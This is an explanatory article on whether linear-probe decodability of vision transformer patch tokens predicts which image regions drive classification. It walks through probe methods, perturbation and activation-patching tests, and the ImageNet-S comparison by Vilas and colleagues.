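# Whether linear-probe decodability predicts which image regions drive a vision transformer's decisions

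## Vision transformers, linear probes and the question

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and keeping a vector for each patch, which it updates layer by layer. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these internal vectors, while the network stays frozen, to find out what information the vectors contain. Suppose a vision transformer classifies a photograph of a zebra standing in grass as "zebra", and a probe trained on the patch vectors also outputs "zebra" for a patch that shows only grass. Does that patch affect the transformer's answer?

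A patch may or may not influence a vision transformer's decision, even if a linear probe can decode information from the patch's vector. The probe's success shows what can be extracted from the vector, but the patch's influence depends on what the rest of the network does with it. The first step is therefore to look at how the network gets from patches to an answer.

### From patches to an answer

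In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) fed image patches instead of words to a transformer, by then the standard design for text. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches of P by P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. At their training resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, 16-pixel patches give 196 and 32-pixel patches give 49. Model names include the patch size, so ViT-B/32 is the "Base" model with 32-pixel patches.

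A 32-pixel colour patch is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A learned matrix turns that list into a shorter vector (768 numbers in the Base model), and the model adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the image. The result is an image token. The model also places one extra vector at the front of the sequence, the class token, usually written [CLS], which doesn't correspond to any patch. Its starting value is the same for every image, so any information it holds about the zebra at the end must have come from the image tokens.

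The tokens then pass through a stack of layers: 12 in the Base model, 24 in "Large", 32 in "Huge". Each layer has an attention step and an MLP step. Attention is the only place where information moves between tokens. From every token the layer computes three vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v, each a linear function of the token. Token i then receives a weighted sum of all the values, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, with weights

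Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the softmax makes the weights for each token positive and sum to 1. If the class token's query matches the key of a stripe patch well, the class token takes in a lot of that patch's value vector. Several such operations, the "heads", run side by side (12 in the Base model), and a further matrix combines their outputs. The MLP, a small two-layer network, then processes each token on its own.

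Neither step replaces the token. Each adds its output to what was already there:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is a normalisation that rescales each vector. The "z +" and "z′ +" terms are residual connections, which carry the old vector forward, so an image token can remain recognisably about its own patch after many layers. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, checked this with centered kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same images. Even in the final layer, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to the input patch at their own location, while tokens at the border also resembled other border patches. This result makes it reasonable to speak of "the grass token" at layer 12, although by then the token is no longer only about grass. Dosovitskiy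 and colleagues found that some attention heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, so there have been many chances for information from other patches to enter each token.

Last comes the readout. The model takes the class token's final vector, multiplies it by a matrix E that has one row per class, and applies a softmax to get probabilities:

p = softmax(E · x), where x is the final class token.

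The original model used a small MLP here during pre-training and the single matrix after fine-tuning. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, treat each row of E as a class prototype. The better the class token matches the zebra row, the higher the probability of "zebra".

The readout uses only the class token, so overwriting all 49 image tokens with noise after the final layer would not change the answer. The final layer's attention step is the last place where image tokens can affect the answer, and it uses the tokens as output by the previous layer.

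Some vision transformers have no class token and instead classify the average of the final image tokens, a method known as global average pooling. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' first attempt at this performed very poorly, but they traced the failure to the learning rate, and with a suitable rate both designs worked about equally well. The designs differ a good deal, though, for the question of which regions matter. Averaging gives every final image token equal weight in the readout. Because averaging and matrix multiplication are both linear, the final score for "zebra" is the mean of the scores the matrix would give each token separately (setting aside where the last normalisation falls). But Raghu and colleagues found that in the higher layers of these models, tokens match their own patches much less closely than in class-token models, so a final token is a poorer stand-in for a region of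 the image.

### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a way to watch what happens inside a network between input and output. The researcher picks a layer, runs images through the model, and collects the vector h that each image produces there. The probe is the function

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b),

where W is a matrix with one row per class and b is a list of offsets. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the training images, p being the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Nothing flows back into the model. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points of a system, and the comparison is apt in one more respect: the fitting problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which training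 could get stuck, so two researchers with the same vectors and the same settings should end up with essentially the same reading.

Decodability means how well a linear probe can recover a label from an internal vector. It depends on the form of the information as much as on its presence. In the textbook sense, a layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the probes' error on ImageNet's 1,000 classes fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last block. The pixels already contained the information, but in a form no linear classifier could use.

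Another result from the same paper is relevant to the grass patch. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, when all its weights were still random. The random layers alone reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. A probe could therefore identify the digit about 98% of the time from the untrained network's vectors, even though the network's own output did not reflect that information.

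### Ten images per class

Training a full probe at every layer of a large model takes time, and for single tokens the number of probes multiplies. Raghu and colleagues therefore used a few-shot recipe that they took over from Dosovitskiy and colleagues. For ImageNet it goes as follows. Take ten labelled training images per class, 10,000 in all, run them through the frozen model and store the vectors from the chosen layer as the rows of a matrix H. Build a matrix Y of targets in which each image has a row of 1,000 numbers, +1 for its correct class and −1 for all the others. Then find the weights B that minimise

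‖HB − Y‖² + λ‖B‖².

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which keeps a probe with few examples from memorising them. This is regularised least squares, and it has an exact solution, B = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀY, so it needs no iterative training. Raghu and colleagues tuned their settings on a held-out part of the training set and measured accuracy on the validation set. Such a probe assigns an image to the class with the largest output, which works even though the outputs are not probabilities.

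In this recipe, the stored vector can be the class token, the average of all tokens, or a single image token. Only single image tokens provide information about regions. A researcher can train a separate probe for each token position or one probe that all positions share. Raghu and colleagues trained probes on individual tokens separately, and Vilas and colleagues followed this approach, with a 10-shot probe for each position and layer of a ViT-B/32. At 224 pixels, this requires 49 × 12 = 588 probes for the image tokens.

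The choice affects what a score means. Under either scheme, each token gets the label of the whole image, whatever its own patch shows. The probe for the top-left corner learns "zebra" from the top-left tokens of ten zebra photographs, most of which presumably show sky, leaves or grass in that corner. It will use anything in those tokens that correlates with zebras, whether attention brought it over from the animal or it is simply what savannah looks like. Tokens over grass can therefore be expected to decode as "zebra" at times, because the probe was trained to give such tokens that label.

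Separate probes also make it harder to compare positions within one image. If position 12 scores higher than position 30, the token at 12 may hold more information about the class, or the probe at 12 may just be a better classifier, perhaps because photographers tend to put animals in the middle of the frame. A shared probe applies one set of weights to all positions and has 490 training vectors per class, where a separate probe has ten, but it misses any information that the model stores differently at different positions. These differences matter little for an accuracy curve averaged over all tokens, such as the one Raghu and colleagues plotted. A shared probe is probably better for ranking the regions of a single image, although researchers have mostly used separate probes on vision transformers so far.

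### A score for one token in one image

Accuracy describes a probe over many images. To rank the patches of one photograph, a researcher needs a number for each token. Vilas and colleagues supply one, which they call class identifiability. Decode the token, sort all classes by their scores from highest to lowest, and find the place of the correct class, counting from zero. With k for that place and |C| for the number of classes, the score is

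r = 1 − k/|C|.

Suppose the correct class is "zebra" and it ranks 11th of 1,000. Ten classes rank ahead of it, so k = 10 and r = 1 − 10/1000 = 0.99. A token scores 1 if the correct class ranks first and 0.001 if it ranks last, which is close to the minimum of 0 that Vilas and colleagues give. The formula uses only the ranking, so it works equally well with scores from a trained probe or from the model's own final matrix applied to the token.

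A score of 0.99 can accompany low top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct class comes first. If a token reveals only that the picture shows a dog, and 100 of the dataset's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, decoding ranks those breeds first in random order. The correct breed then sits, on average, halfway down the first hundred, which gives a mean score of about 0.95 but a top-1 accuracy of 1%. If the correct class always came second, the mean score would be 0.999 and top-1 accuracy would be zero. Pure guessing averages about 0.5. Rank scores are therefore useful for detecting partial information but a poor guide to whether that information is enough to identify the correct class.

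For this reason Vilas and colleagues also count how many tokens reach a score of exactly 1, which is top-1 accuracy token by token. In one such count, they used the model's own matrix to decode the last layer's image tokens on ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet in which annotators have outlined the objects. In 95.58% of images, at least one token of ViT-B/32 ranked the correct class first, while the model itself classified 81.71% correctly. So in at least about 14% of images, the correct class could be decoded from some token even though the model's answer was wrong. The comparison favors the tokens, because each image offers dozens of chances to be right and the count uses the true label to pick the winner.

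### Decodability and influence

The grass patch can now have two numbers. Its decodability is the score that a probe assigns to "zebra" from its token. Its influence is how much the model's output changes when someone alters the patch or its token. In the simplest form,

influence of patch i = p(zebra | whole image) − p(zebra | image without patch i).

Estimating a patch's effect on the model's decision takes an intervention, such as a removal test, in which researchers delete patches and track the model's accuracy. This effect can be negative if the patch was pulling the model towards another class. A probe runs alongside the model without changing its output. This is its main attraction as an instrument, but it is also why a probe cannot by itself show what the output depends on.

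A token can be highly decodable and have no influence on the model's decision. In a model that classifies from a class token, the image tokens that leave the last layer have no influence, however well they decode, because the readout never receives them. In earlier layers, the influence of image tokens can vary. The grass token at layer 8 may hold a good copy of the "zebra" information that attention brought over from the animal. If the class token draws on the animal's own tokens, the copy is redundant, and deleting the grass changes nothing. Or later attention steps may draw on the grass token but pass on parts of its vector other than the part the probe found. Vilas and colleagues warn more generally that a probe can succeed on features that separate the classes well but that the model does not use when it classifies.

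A region can also drive the decision when a linear probe cannot decode the class from its tokens. In an early layer, the token over a piece of the zebra's flank may encode little more than a few slanting edges. No linear probe could identify a zebra from those alone, since deckchairs and barcodes have edges too. But later layers may combine many such tokens to recognize the zebra, and removing them would then ruin the answer.

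One reason to use decodability as a map of influence is convenience. A trained probe gives a number for every token from one pass through the model. Because the tokens lie on a grid, the numbers form a heatmap over the photograph that looks just like the heatmaps used to show what a model relied on. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, an introduction to tools for this kind of work, offers interactive plots of a vision transformer's predictions layer by layer and patch by patch. The way probes are usually described also encourages people to read decodability as influence. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding software vulnerabilities with language models, presents probes as a source of insight into how a model processes information and lists identifying task-relevant components among their uses.

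There is also a reasonable argument that decodability predicts influence. The model ends in a linear classifier, which can use class information in linear form, and Alain and Bengio point out that training directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. This information should also appear earliest and most strongly in the tokens that depict the object, such as the stripes in a picture of a zebra, as Vilas and colleagues initially hypothesized. If the class token gathers its evidence from those same tokens, maps of decodability and influence should highlight roughly the same places.

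The argument is weakest in the step from the readout to the image tokens. The pressure that Alain and Bengio describe acts on the vector that the readout receives, which in the standard design is the class token. They treat separability elsewhere in the network as a by-product. An image token affects the decision only through what later attention steps carry from it to the class token, and a probe on that image token does not measure that transfer. The argument therefore makes agreement between the two maps plausible but does not establish it. Researchers can test for agreement by removing image tokens in the order of their probe scores and checking whether the model's accuracy responds differently than it does when they remove tokens at random.

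## How perturbation tests measure the importance of image regions

A removal test can use any set of image patch scores, whether they come from a probe, attention weights or gradients. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) used two such tests to compare heatmap methods for a vision transformer, and Vilas and colleagues later applied both to probe scores. The outcome depends a good deal on how the researcher removes a patch and on whether other patches contain the same evidence.

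### Removing patches in order

The researcher first runs each intact image through the model, scores its patches and sorts them by score. This order stays fixed for the rest of the test. The researcher then removes a share of the patches from every image, runs the model on the remaining patches and records its accuracy, and repeats this with larger shares. Plotting accuracy against the share removed gives a curve, and the area under the curve summarizes the results in one number.

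In the positive test, the highest-scored patches go first. Suppose a model classifies 80% of the intact images correctly, and its accuracy falls to 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0 as the researcher removes a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the patches. Each of the four slices under the curve is 0.25 wide, and its height is the average of the accuracies at its two ends:

area = 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.325.

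In the positive test, which removes the highest-scored patches first, a low area under the accuracy curve is good, because accuracy should collapse early if the model needs those patches. The negative test removes the lowest-scored patches first, so a high area is good. If the same scores are sound, accuracy in the negative test might be 0.80, 0.78, 0.70, 0.50 and 0 as patches are removed, for an area of 0.595.

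A random removal order gives the same area in both directions, on average, because its reverse is also random. A gap between the two areas therefore suggests that the order reflects importance. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with a ViT-Base model, Chefer and colleagues got areas of 17.03% (positive) and 54.16% (negative) for their own heatmaps, which combine gradients with a measure of relevance traced back through the layers. The last layer's raw attention weights gave 23.99% and 45.55%. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the class score backwards through the network, gave 41.94% and 43.49%, so its order was hardly better than a random one by this measure. These areas cover only the range from 10% to 90% removed, so they can't be compared with areas that other papers compute over the full range.

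Chefer and colleagues also drew the heatmaps for each image's true class instead of the predicted class, and their method's areas improved slightly, to 16.04% and 55.04%. The test measures accuracy against the true label, so scores that use that label, including class identifiability, have a small advantage.

Accuracy is a coarse measure. If removing a patch lowers the probability of "zebra" from 0.95 to 0.60, the patch has an influence of 0.35, but the image still counts as correct. Many researchers therefore track the probability of the class, in a pair of tests called deletion and insertion. Deletion is the positive test with probability in place of accuracy. Insertion starts with everything removed and restores the highest-scored parts first. If both tests use the same method of removal, restoring the top 30% gives the same image as removing the bottom 70% in a negative test. If they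 also track the same output, the insertion curve is the negative curve read from right to left, and the areas under the two curves are equal.

The positive and negative tests can rank the same heatmap methods differently. The method proposed in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) beat its baseline in the negative test by an average of 3.97 points over three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers, but fell behind it in half of the positive comparisons, by up to 1.2 points. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) describes one cause. If a method wrongly assigns some importance to the background or to an object of a competing class, the positive test won't reveal the error as long as the true object still scores higher. The negative test can, because those patches stay in the image longer than they should. In the paper's example, the competing object is a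 zebra. If a method gives the zebra a negative score, the negative test removes it early, which helps the target class.

### What a removed patch leaves behind

"Removing" a patch can mean several operations, which give the model quite different inputs. The simplest is to overwrite the patch's pixels with black, the dataset's average colour or noise. But a black square is also an image feature, and ordinary training photographs rarely include a zebra partly covered by black squares. The model's response may be due as much to the squares as to the missing stripes. The out-of-distribution objection is that altered images can be so unlike the training images that the model's behaviour on them is a poor guide to its behaviour on normal ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, shows a case in which a model seems to base its prediction on the pattern of masked areas instead of the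 visible parts of the image, an effect called missingness bias.

Blurring produces a more natural picture but removes less information, since a blurred patch of savannah is still yellow-green. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the choice of fill matters by running deletion and insertion on 5,000 ImageNet images with four kinds of fill. One of the eleven methods tested on ViT-Base was Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient of the class score over a path from a blank image to the real one. It had the worst insertion area of the eleven when the fill was the mean colour, black or random (0.19, 0.16 and 0.15), and the best when the fill was blur (0.69). The heatmaps and the model were the same each time, so a test with only one fill could have ranked Integrated Gradients either first or last.

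Integrated Gradients also did best on deletion, whichever fill was used. Englebert and colleagues examined which pixels were deleted under its ranking in a photograph of a jacamar, a tropical bird. The missing pixels were scattered across the whole picture and the bird's shape was still plain to a human eye, but the model's score had dropped quickly. The speckled pattern itself probably caused some of that drop. If so, a low deletion area partly reflects how well a method disrupts the model.

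Another option is to set the patch's token to zero inside the model instead of changing the pixels. The zeroed token still receives attention, so this method is less clean than it looks. Ignoring the learned offsets, a zero token has a zero key, so its score with any query is 0, which the softmax turns into a weight of e⁰ = 1 before normalizing. Suppose the class token's query has a score of 2 with one stripe token, giving a weight of e² ≈ 7.39, and the other 48 image tokens are zeroed. The stripe token then gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 48) ≈ 13% of the attention that goes to image tokens. The zeroed tokens get the other 87% and contribute nothing. By the next layer they are no longer zero, because attention has added new information to them.

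Dropping the token from the sequence avoids this. The softmax then runs over only the remaining tokens, and in the example the stripe token gets all the attention that goes to image tokens. Attention accepts any number of tokens, and each token already carries its position, so the model can run on what is left without any filler. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, removed tokens this way from models that answer questions about images. Those models kept some accuracy with every image token gone, since they could still guess from the question. An image classifier has no other input, so with no patches left it must give the same answer for every image.

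Englebert and colleagues based their heatmap method, Transformer Input Sampling, on token dropping. It classifies an image many times, each time using only half of its 196 tokens. To choose which tokens to keep, it uses the model's activations on the intact image. Each number in each layer's vectors forms a pattern over the 196 patches, which makes 12 × 768 = 9,216 patterns in a Base model. A clustering algorithm merges these into 1,024 average patterns. For each one, the method keeps the 98 tokens with the highest values and drops the others before the first layer. A patch's score is the average class score over all the selections that contain it. If a patch appears in three selections with "zebra" scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it scores 0.8. A patch of grass that often appears in the same selections as the stripes will therefore share some of their credit. *AtMan* (2023) describes a method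 that instead keeps all the tokens and changes the attention they receive throughout the layers.

Dropping patches from a transformer seems to do less harm than blanking them in a convolutional network. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that a convolutional network slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so it needs a value at every location, while a transformer can process an image without the deleted region. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows partly masked images that vision transformers still classified correctly without the masked tokens, while the convolutional ResNet-50 assigned them to plausible but wrong classes. These are selected examples, and they compare two operations as well as two architectures, since ResNet-50 received filled-in pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* also reports that transformers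 suffer much less from missingness bias. However, a standard classifier is trained on complete grids, so an image with only 20 of its 196 tokens is still unfamiliar input, and the positions of the missing tokens may trace the outline of the removed object.

The usual control condition removes patches in random order. According to the same textbook, this scatters holes over the image, which may disrupt a model's output more than an orderly removal of the same size. Following a smooth heatmap tends to remove patches in blocks. The heatmap would then beat the random order in the negative test partly because removing blocks does less damage, even if the heatmap had little to do with importance. In the positive test, the same effect would count against it. Token dropping probably reduces this problem, since it leaves no artificial edges between filled and unfilled pixels.

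### When two patches hold the same evidence

A perfect method of removal would still leave the problem of redundancy. A zebra has stripes on many patches, and a model may need only some of them. Take the extreme case in which the class score is the larger of two patches' evidence, and each patch supplies 3:

score = max(3, 3) = 3.

Remove either patch and the score is still 3, so each has an influence of zero. Remove both and the score falls to 0. Measured one at a time, neither patch matters, although together they account for the entire score. The reverse happens when the model needs both patches, as with score = min(3, 3). Now either removal costs the full 3 points, and the two influences add up to 6 for a score that was only 3. Inserting a single patch into an empty image gives yet another picture:

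| Class score | Drop after removing one patch | Drop after removing both | Score of one patch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(3, 3): either patch suffices | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| min(3, 3): the model needs both | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Gradual removal handles redundancy better than one-at-a-time removal because it eventually removes both copies, though how soon depends on the order. Suppose an image has ten patches and the two redundant ones rank first and second. In a positive test, the score collapses after two removals. If they rank first and ninth, the score holds until the ninth removal, and the resulting large area counts against the ranking. Both rankings do perfectly in the negative test, because the top-ranked patch stays until the very end and keeps the score at 3.

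### Activation patching

Removal tests act on the input, or on tokens before the first layer. Activation patching acts on the vectors that the model has computed along the way. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, define it as follows. Let f be a model and hₗ(x) its internal vectors at layer l for input x. Choose a source input c, a target input c′, a set of tokens S and a set of layers Λ. Run the model on the target, but at every layer in Λ use

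hₗ(c\*)_S = hₗ(c)_S for the selected tokens, and

hₗ(c\*)_¬S = hₗ(c′)_¬S for all the others.

Here c\* is the resulting mixed run. The model computes everything else as usual, and the researcher compares its output, f(c\*), with the output for the unmodified target. With the zebra photograph as the source and a blank image as the target, the comparison tests whether the selected vectors are enough to produce "zebra". With the roles exchanged, vectors from the blank image replace some of those in the zebra run, and the comparison tests whether the model needs the original vectors to produce "zebra".

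Izadi and colleagues use activation patching because deleting patches one by one underrates redundant evidence, and altering pixels gives the model an unfamiliar input. They add that inserting a lone patch into a blank or blurred image ignores the way patches work together, as in the min case. A patch of stripes that the model would recognise as part of a flank may be meaningless on a white background. In activation patching, the model processes the whole photograph before the researcher transfers the vector for that patch, so the vector already reflects the patch's surroundings.

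The procedure runs the model once on the photograph and once on a white image, storing the vectors from both. To score a patch, it copies the photograph's vectors for the 3 by 3 block centred on that patch into the white image's run. It does this from the first layer up to two thirds of the depth, or layer 16 in a 24-layer model. The class token is recomputed at each layer and can draw on these nine tokens and the blank ones around them. After layer 16, the nine tokens also update. The final score for the class is the patch's score, and repeating this for every patch gives a heatmap. To save time, the model can process all patches in one pass, with a separate class token for each.

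Two of these settings affect what the score means. The method uses a block of nine tokens because a single token often carried too little information to change the output, and the single-token version did worst in Izadi and colleagues' comparison of neighbourhoods. A patch's score therefore partly reflects its neighbours. The cut-off at two thirds is a compromise. Patching only the early layers transfers simple visual features with little class information. Attention among the patches of one object, relative to attention elsewhere, is strongest around the middle of the network. In later layers the object's tokens exchange more information with the background, so a vector carries less information about its own location. The colour of the blank image made little difference to insertion and deletion.

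Izadi and colleagues ran their main experiments on ImageNet with four large vision transformers (ViT-L/16, CLIP-L/14, DINOv2-L/14 and DeiT3-L/16). They also tested other model sizes, and tested a ViT-B/16 on Oxford-IIIT-Pet, ImageNet-Hard and Food-101, using 500 random images from each dataset. They compared their method with ten others by deletion area, insertion area and insertion minus deletion, where a larger difference is better. The comparison also included two simple pixel-based controls, one that deletes a 3-by-3 block from the photograph and one that inserts such a block into a blank image. The table gives insertion minus deletion, in points.

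| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 30.8 | 41.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 |
| Best of the ten other methods | 22.8 | 31.0 | 28.5 | 35.8 |
| Pixel insertion | 13.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 31.2 |
| Pixel deletion | 10.9 | 12.0 | 20.4 | 18.8 |

Activation patching beats the best of the ten other methods by about 8 points or more on three of the models and comes second on DeiT3. It also scores highest on Oxford-IIIT-Pet and, narrowly, on Food-101, but on ImageNet-Hard it scores 20.3 against 23.1 for RISE, a method based on random masks. The table's values for pixel insertion are the differences between the insertion and deletion areas that Izadi and colleagues report. The differences they print for this control are much lower (14.9 rather than 31.5 for CLIP, for example), which makes the advantage of transferring internal vectors look larger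 than it is. Switching from pixel deletion to pixel insertion accounts for about 20 of the 30 points gained on CLIP and about 12 of 14 on DeiT3, but on ViT-L/16 most of the gain comes from transferring internal vectors.

A second set of measures compared the heatmaps with human outlines of the objects. The highest-scored point fell on the object in 73% of images for ViT-L/16, 74% for CLIP and 83% for DeiT3, more often than with any of the ten other methods. For DINOv2 it did so in only 41% of images, compared with 52% for pixel insertion. These figures are weaker evidence of influence than the insertion and deletion areas, because if a model recognises zebras partly by the savannah, an accurate heatmap should highlight some of the grass.

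The insertion and deletion areas have a weakness in this setting because they come from altering pixels, the kind of intervention that Izadi and colleagues criticise. Their redundancy argument mostly concerns deleting single patches, so it applies less to a gradual test, but their out-of-distribution objection applies in full. That objection also applies to their own method to some extent. They acknowledge that a run mixing zebra vectors with blank ones doesn't follow the normal distribution of activations, and they rely on the observation that vision transformers seem to cope with this.

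They also tried the method on four convolutional networks and attribute weaker results there to those networks' lower tolerance of unfamiliar inputs. Insertion areas were mostly lower than for the large transformers (56 to 67 points against 65 to 80), which fits that explanation, but insertion minus deletion was higher (42 to 49 against 31 to 42), which does not. The networks also differ in accuracy and confidence, so the comparison is weak evidence about tolerance either way.

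### What it means to drive the decision

The grass token from the earlier example holds a redundant copy of the animal's "zebra" information. A probe on it outputs "zebra", yet deleting the grass patch changes nothing, and pasting its pixels into a white image doesn't produce "zebra" either. But transferring the token's middle-layer vector into a run on a blank image may well produce a high "zebra" score, because the class token has no stripes to draw on and uses the transferred information instead. The probe would then agree with activation patching and disagree with both pixel measures, without any of them being wrong.

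Perturbation tests disagree because each measures a different kind of dependence. Removing one patch tests whether the model needs it when all the others are present. Inserting its pixels into a blank image tests whether the patch is enough without any context. Activation patching from a photograph into a blank image tests whether the patch's vector is enough, including any information that attention has brought into it from other patches. A probe reads the same vector, so it is more likely to agree with activation patching than with pixel removal. But patching has an effect only if the class token picks up the information, whereas a probe can decode it either way.

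Gradual removal tests a whole ranking of patches. A low area under the curve in the positive test means that the model fails without the top-scored patches, and a high area in the negative test means that it still performs well with little else. When the ranking comes from a probe, the tests show whether the model depends on the most decodable patches as a group and whether it can do without the least decodable ones. They don't establish the influence of any single patch, so a probe's ranking could do well on both tests and still be wrong about one region, such as the grass.

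## The direct comparison on ImageNet-S

Vilas and colleagues ranked the image tokens of a ViT-B/32 by how well linear probes could decode the correct class from them, then removed the tokens in that order and tracked the model's accuracy. This appears to be the only published experiment that directly compares probe scores for image regions with a removal test. The probes often decoded the class well, but their scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's decision.

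Vilas and colleagues ran the removal tests to support their warning that a trained probe can succeed on features the model doesn't use. The tests were part of their argument for decoding with the model's own final matrix E instead, which needs no extra training.

### Ranking tokens by probe score

*Analyzing Vision Transformers in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) used five validation images picked at random from each ImageNet-S class. The guide to the paper's code uses the 919-class version of the dataset, which makes 4,595 images.

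Vilas and colleagues used the 10-shot recipe to fit a separate probe for each layer and token position, so each probe learned from about 10 × 919 = 9,190 vectors. They applied the probes to the validation images, ranked the tokens by class identifiability, and used that ranking for both the negative and the positive removal test. They don't state the input size or how many tokens each step removed. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the model would have 49 image tokens.

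Each token has twelve probe scores, one per layer. It is unclear from the written description whether each layer's scores produced a separate removal order or the scores from all layers were combined into one. This matters because scores from different depths may not be equally suited to the test, as explained later in this section.

In some inner layers, the probes had better top-1 accuracy than the matrix E, but their scores "do not significantly predict the relevance of the image tokens". Vilas and colleagues show the probes' areas under the accuracy curve only in a chart without printed values, and they don't name the significance test. The wording suggests that they compared the probes' ordering of the tokens with a random one, as they did for their own method.

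How much a non-significant result rules out depends on whether the test treated images or layers as its samples. With 4,595 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a test across images should detect a difference of a few points. A test across the model's 12 layers could miss a much larger difference. Probe scores and relevance could therefore still be related, but too weakly or inconsistently for this test to detect.

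### The gradient map used for comparison

A failed ranking means little unless some other ranking succeeds in the same test. Vilas and colleagues compared the probes with an importance map of their own, which estimates how much the class token would move towards the correct class if it paid a little more attention to a given image token. They compute it as follows:

1. Take the class token's vector in block b (another word for a layer) and multiply it by E. This gives a score for every class, as if the model had to answer at that point.
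2. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the class of interest c, ℓ = −log p_c, from these scores.
3. Take the gradient of the loss with respect to aᵢ, the attention weight that the class token gives to image token i in one head. Reverse its sign, so that a token that would lower the loss gets a positive score: sᵢ = −∂ℓ/∂aᵢ.
4. Do this for every head in every block and add up the results. In a Base model, each image token's final score is the sum of 12 × 12 = 144 such gradients.

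A little algebra shows what the score contains. Let uᵢ be the vector that image token i adds to the class token per unit of attention in one head, and let eₖ be the row of E for class k. If the loss comes directly after the attention step, and leaving aside normalisation,

sᵢ = e_c · uᵢ − Σₖ pₖ (eₖ · uᵢ).

The term e_c · uᵢ is the token's support for the correct class. The sum is its average support for all classes, weighted by each class's current probability at the class token. Suppose the correct class is "zebra", and the class token currently gives 40% to "zebra" and 60% to "horse". A stripe token that adds 2 points to the zebra score and 1 to the horse score gets 2 − (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.6. A grass token that adds 1 point to both gets 0, because it doesn't help distinguish the two.

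The same stripe token scores only 0.01 if the class token already gives "zebra" a probability of 99%. The total therefore mostly reflects blocks where the class token does not yet give the correct class a high probability.

The formula does not include the attention weight. An image token can get a high score even if the class token barely attends to it, because the gradient measures the effect that more attention would have. Vilas and colleagues suggest that comparing the map with the actual attention weights can reveal which parts of an image the network neglects. They also draw maps of the same image for different classes, for example for a photograph of an impala that the model classified as an ibex. The heatmaps of Chefer and colleagues don't use only gradients, so they depend more on what happened in the actual run.

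In the removal tests on ViT-B/32, the two methods came out close together:

| Importance map | Negative test, area (higher is better) | Positive test, area (lower is better) | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map of Vilas and colleagues | 83.63% | 41.28% | 42.35 points |
| Heatmaps of Chefer and colleagues | 84.54% | 39.29% | 45.25 points |

The older method was slightly better in both tests. The gradient map was significantly better than a random removal order in both directions. When Vilas and colleagues removed tokens starting with the least important, they could remove up to 60% of them, about 29 of 49, and the model's accuracy held steady or improved.

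Both negative areas are higher than the 81.71% of intact images that ViT-B/32 classified correctly. Unless Vilas and colleagues rescaled the areas, each is an average accuracy over the test, so accuracy must have risen above its starting level for part of it. The use of the correct label probably explains this rise. If the map is drawn for the correct class, the lowest-scoring tokens are those that favour other classes, and removing them corrects some wrong answers. The 83.63% then overstates how well the map would identify dispensable tokens in an image whose label is unknown. But class identifiability uses the correct label too, so access to the label can't explain why the gradient map succeeded and the probes didn't.

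These areas also can't be compared with the much lower ones that Chefer and colleagues published for the same heatmap method, because they masked pixels, used smaller patches and different images, and covered only part of the removal range.

### Two differences at once

The gradient map is a positive control, meaning a case in which the test should give a positive result and does. On ViT-B/32, two rankings did much better than chance in their two directions, so removing tokens doesn't harm the model so much, and its tokens aren't so redundant, that no ranking could succeed. The control also makes it harder to blame the probes' failure on out-of-distribution inputs, since the gradient map was tested on the same inputs.

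As evidence about what is wrong with probes, the comparison is weaker. Vilas and colleagues attribute the failure to the use of a trained decoder. To test that explanation, they would need to decode the same image tokens with E, rank them by the result and remove them. But the gradient map never decodes an image token. It applies E to the class token and scores each image token by its effect there. The two rankings therefore differ in the decoder and also in what they measure:

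| Decoder | Score from the image token's own vector | Score from the image token's effect on the class token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | Tested: did not significantly predict relevance | Not tested |
| The model's own matrix E | Not tested | Tested: significantly better than random |

This is easy to overlook because the paper uses "our framework" for both decoding tokens with E and the gradient map. It compares the probes' accuracy to that of decoding with E, but its removal tests compare the probes to the gradient map.

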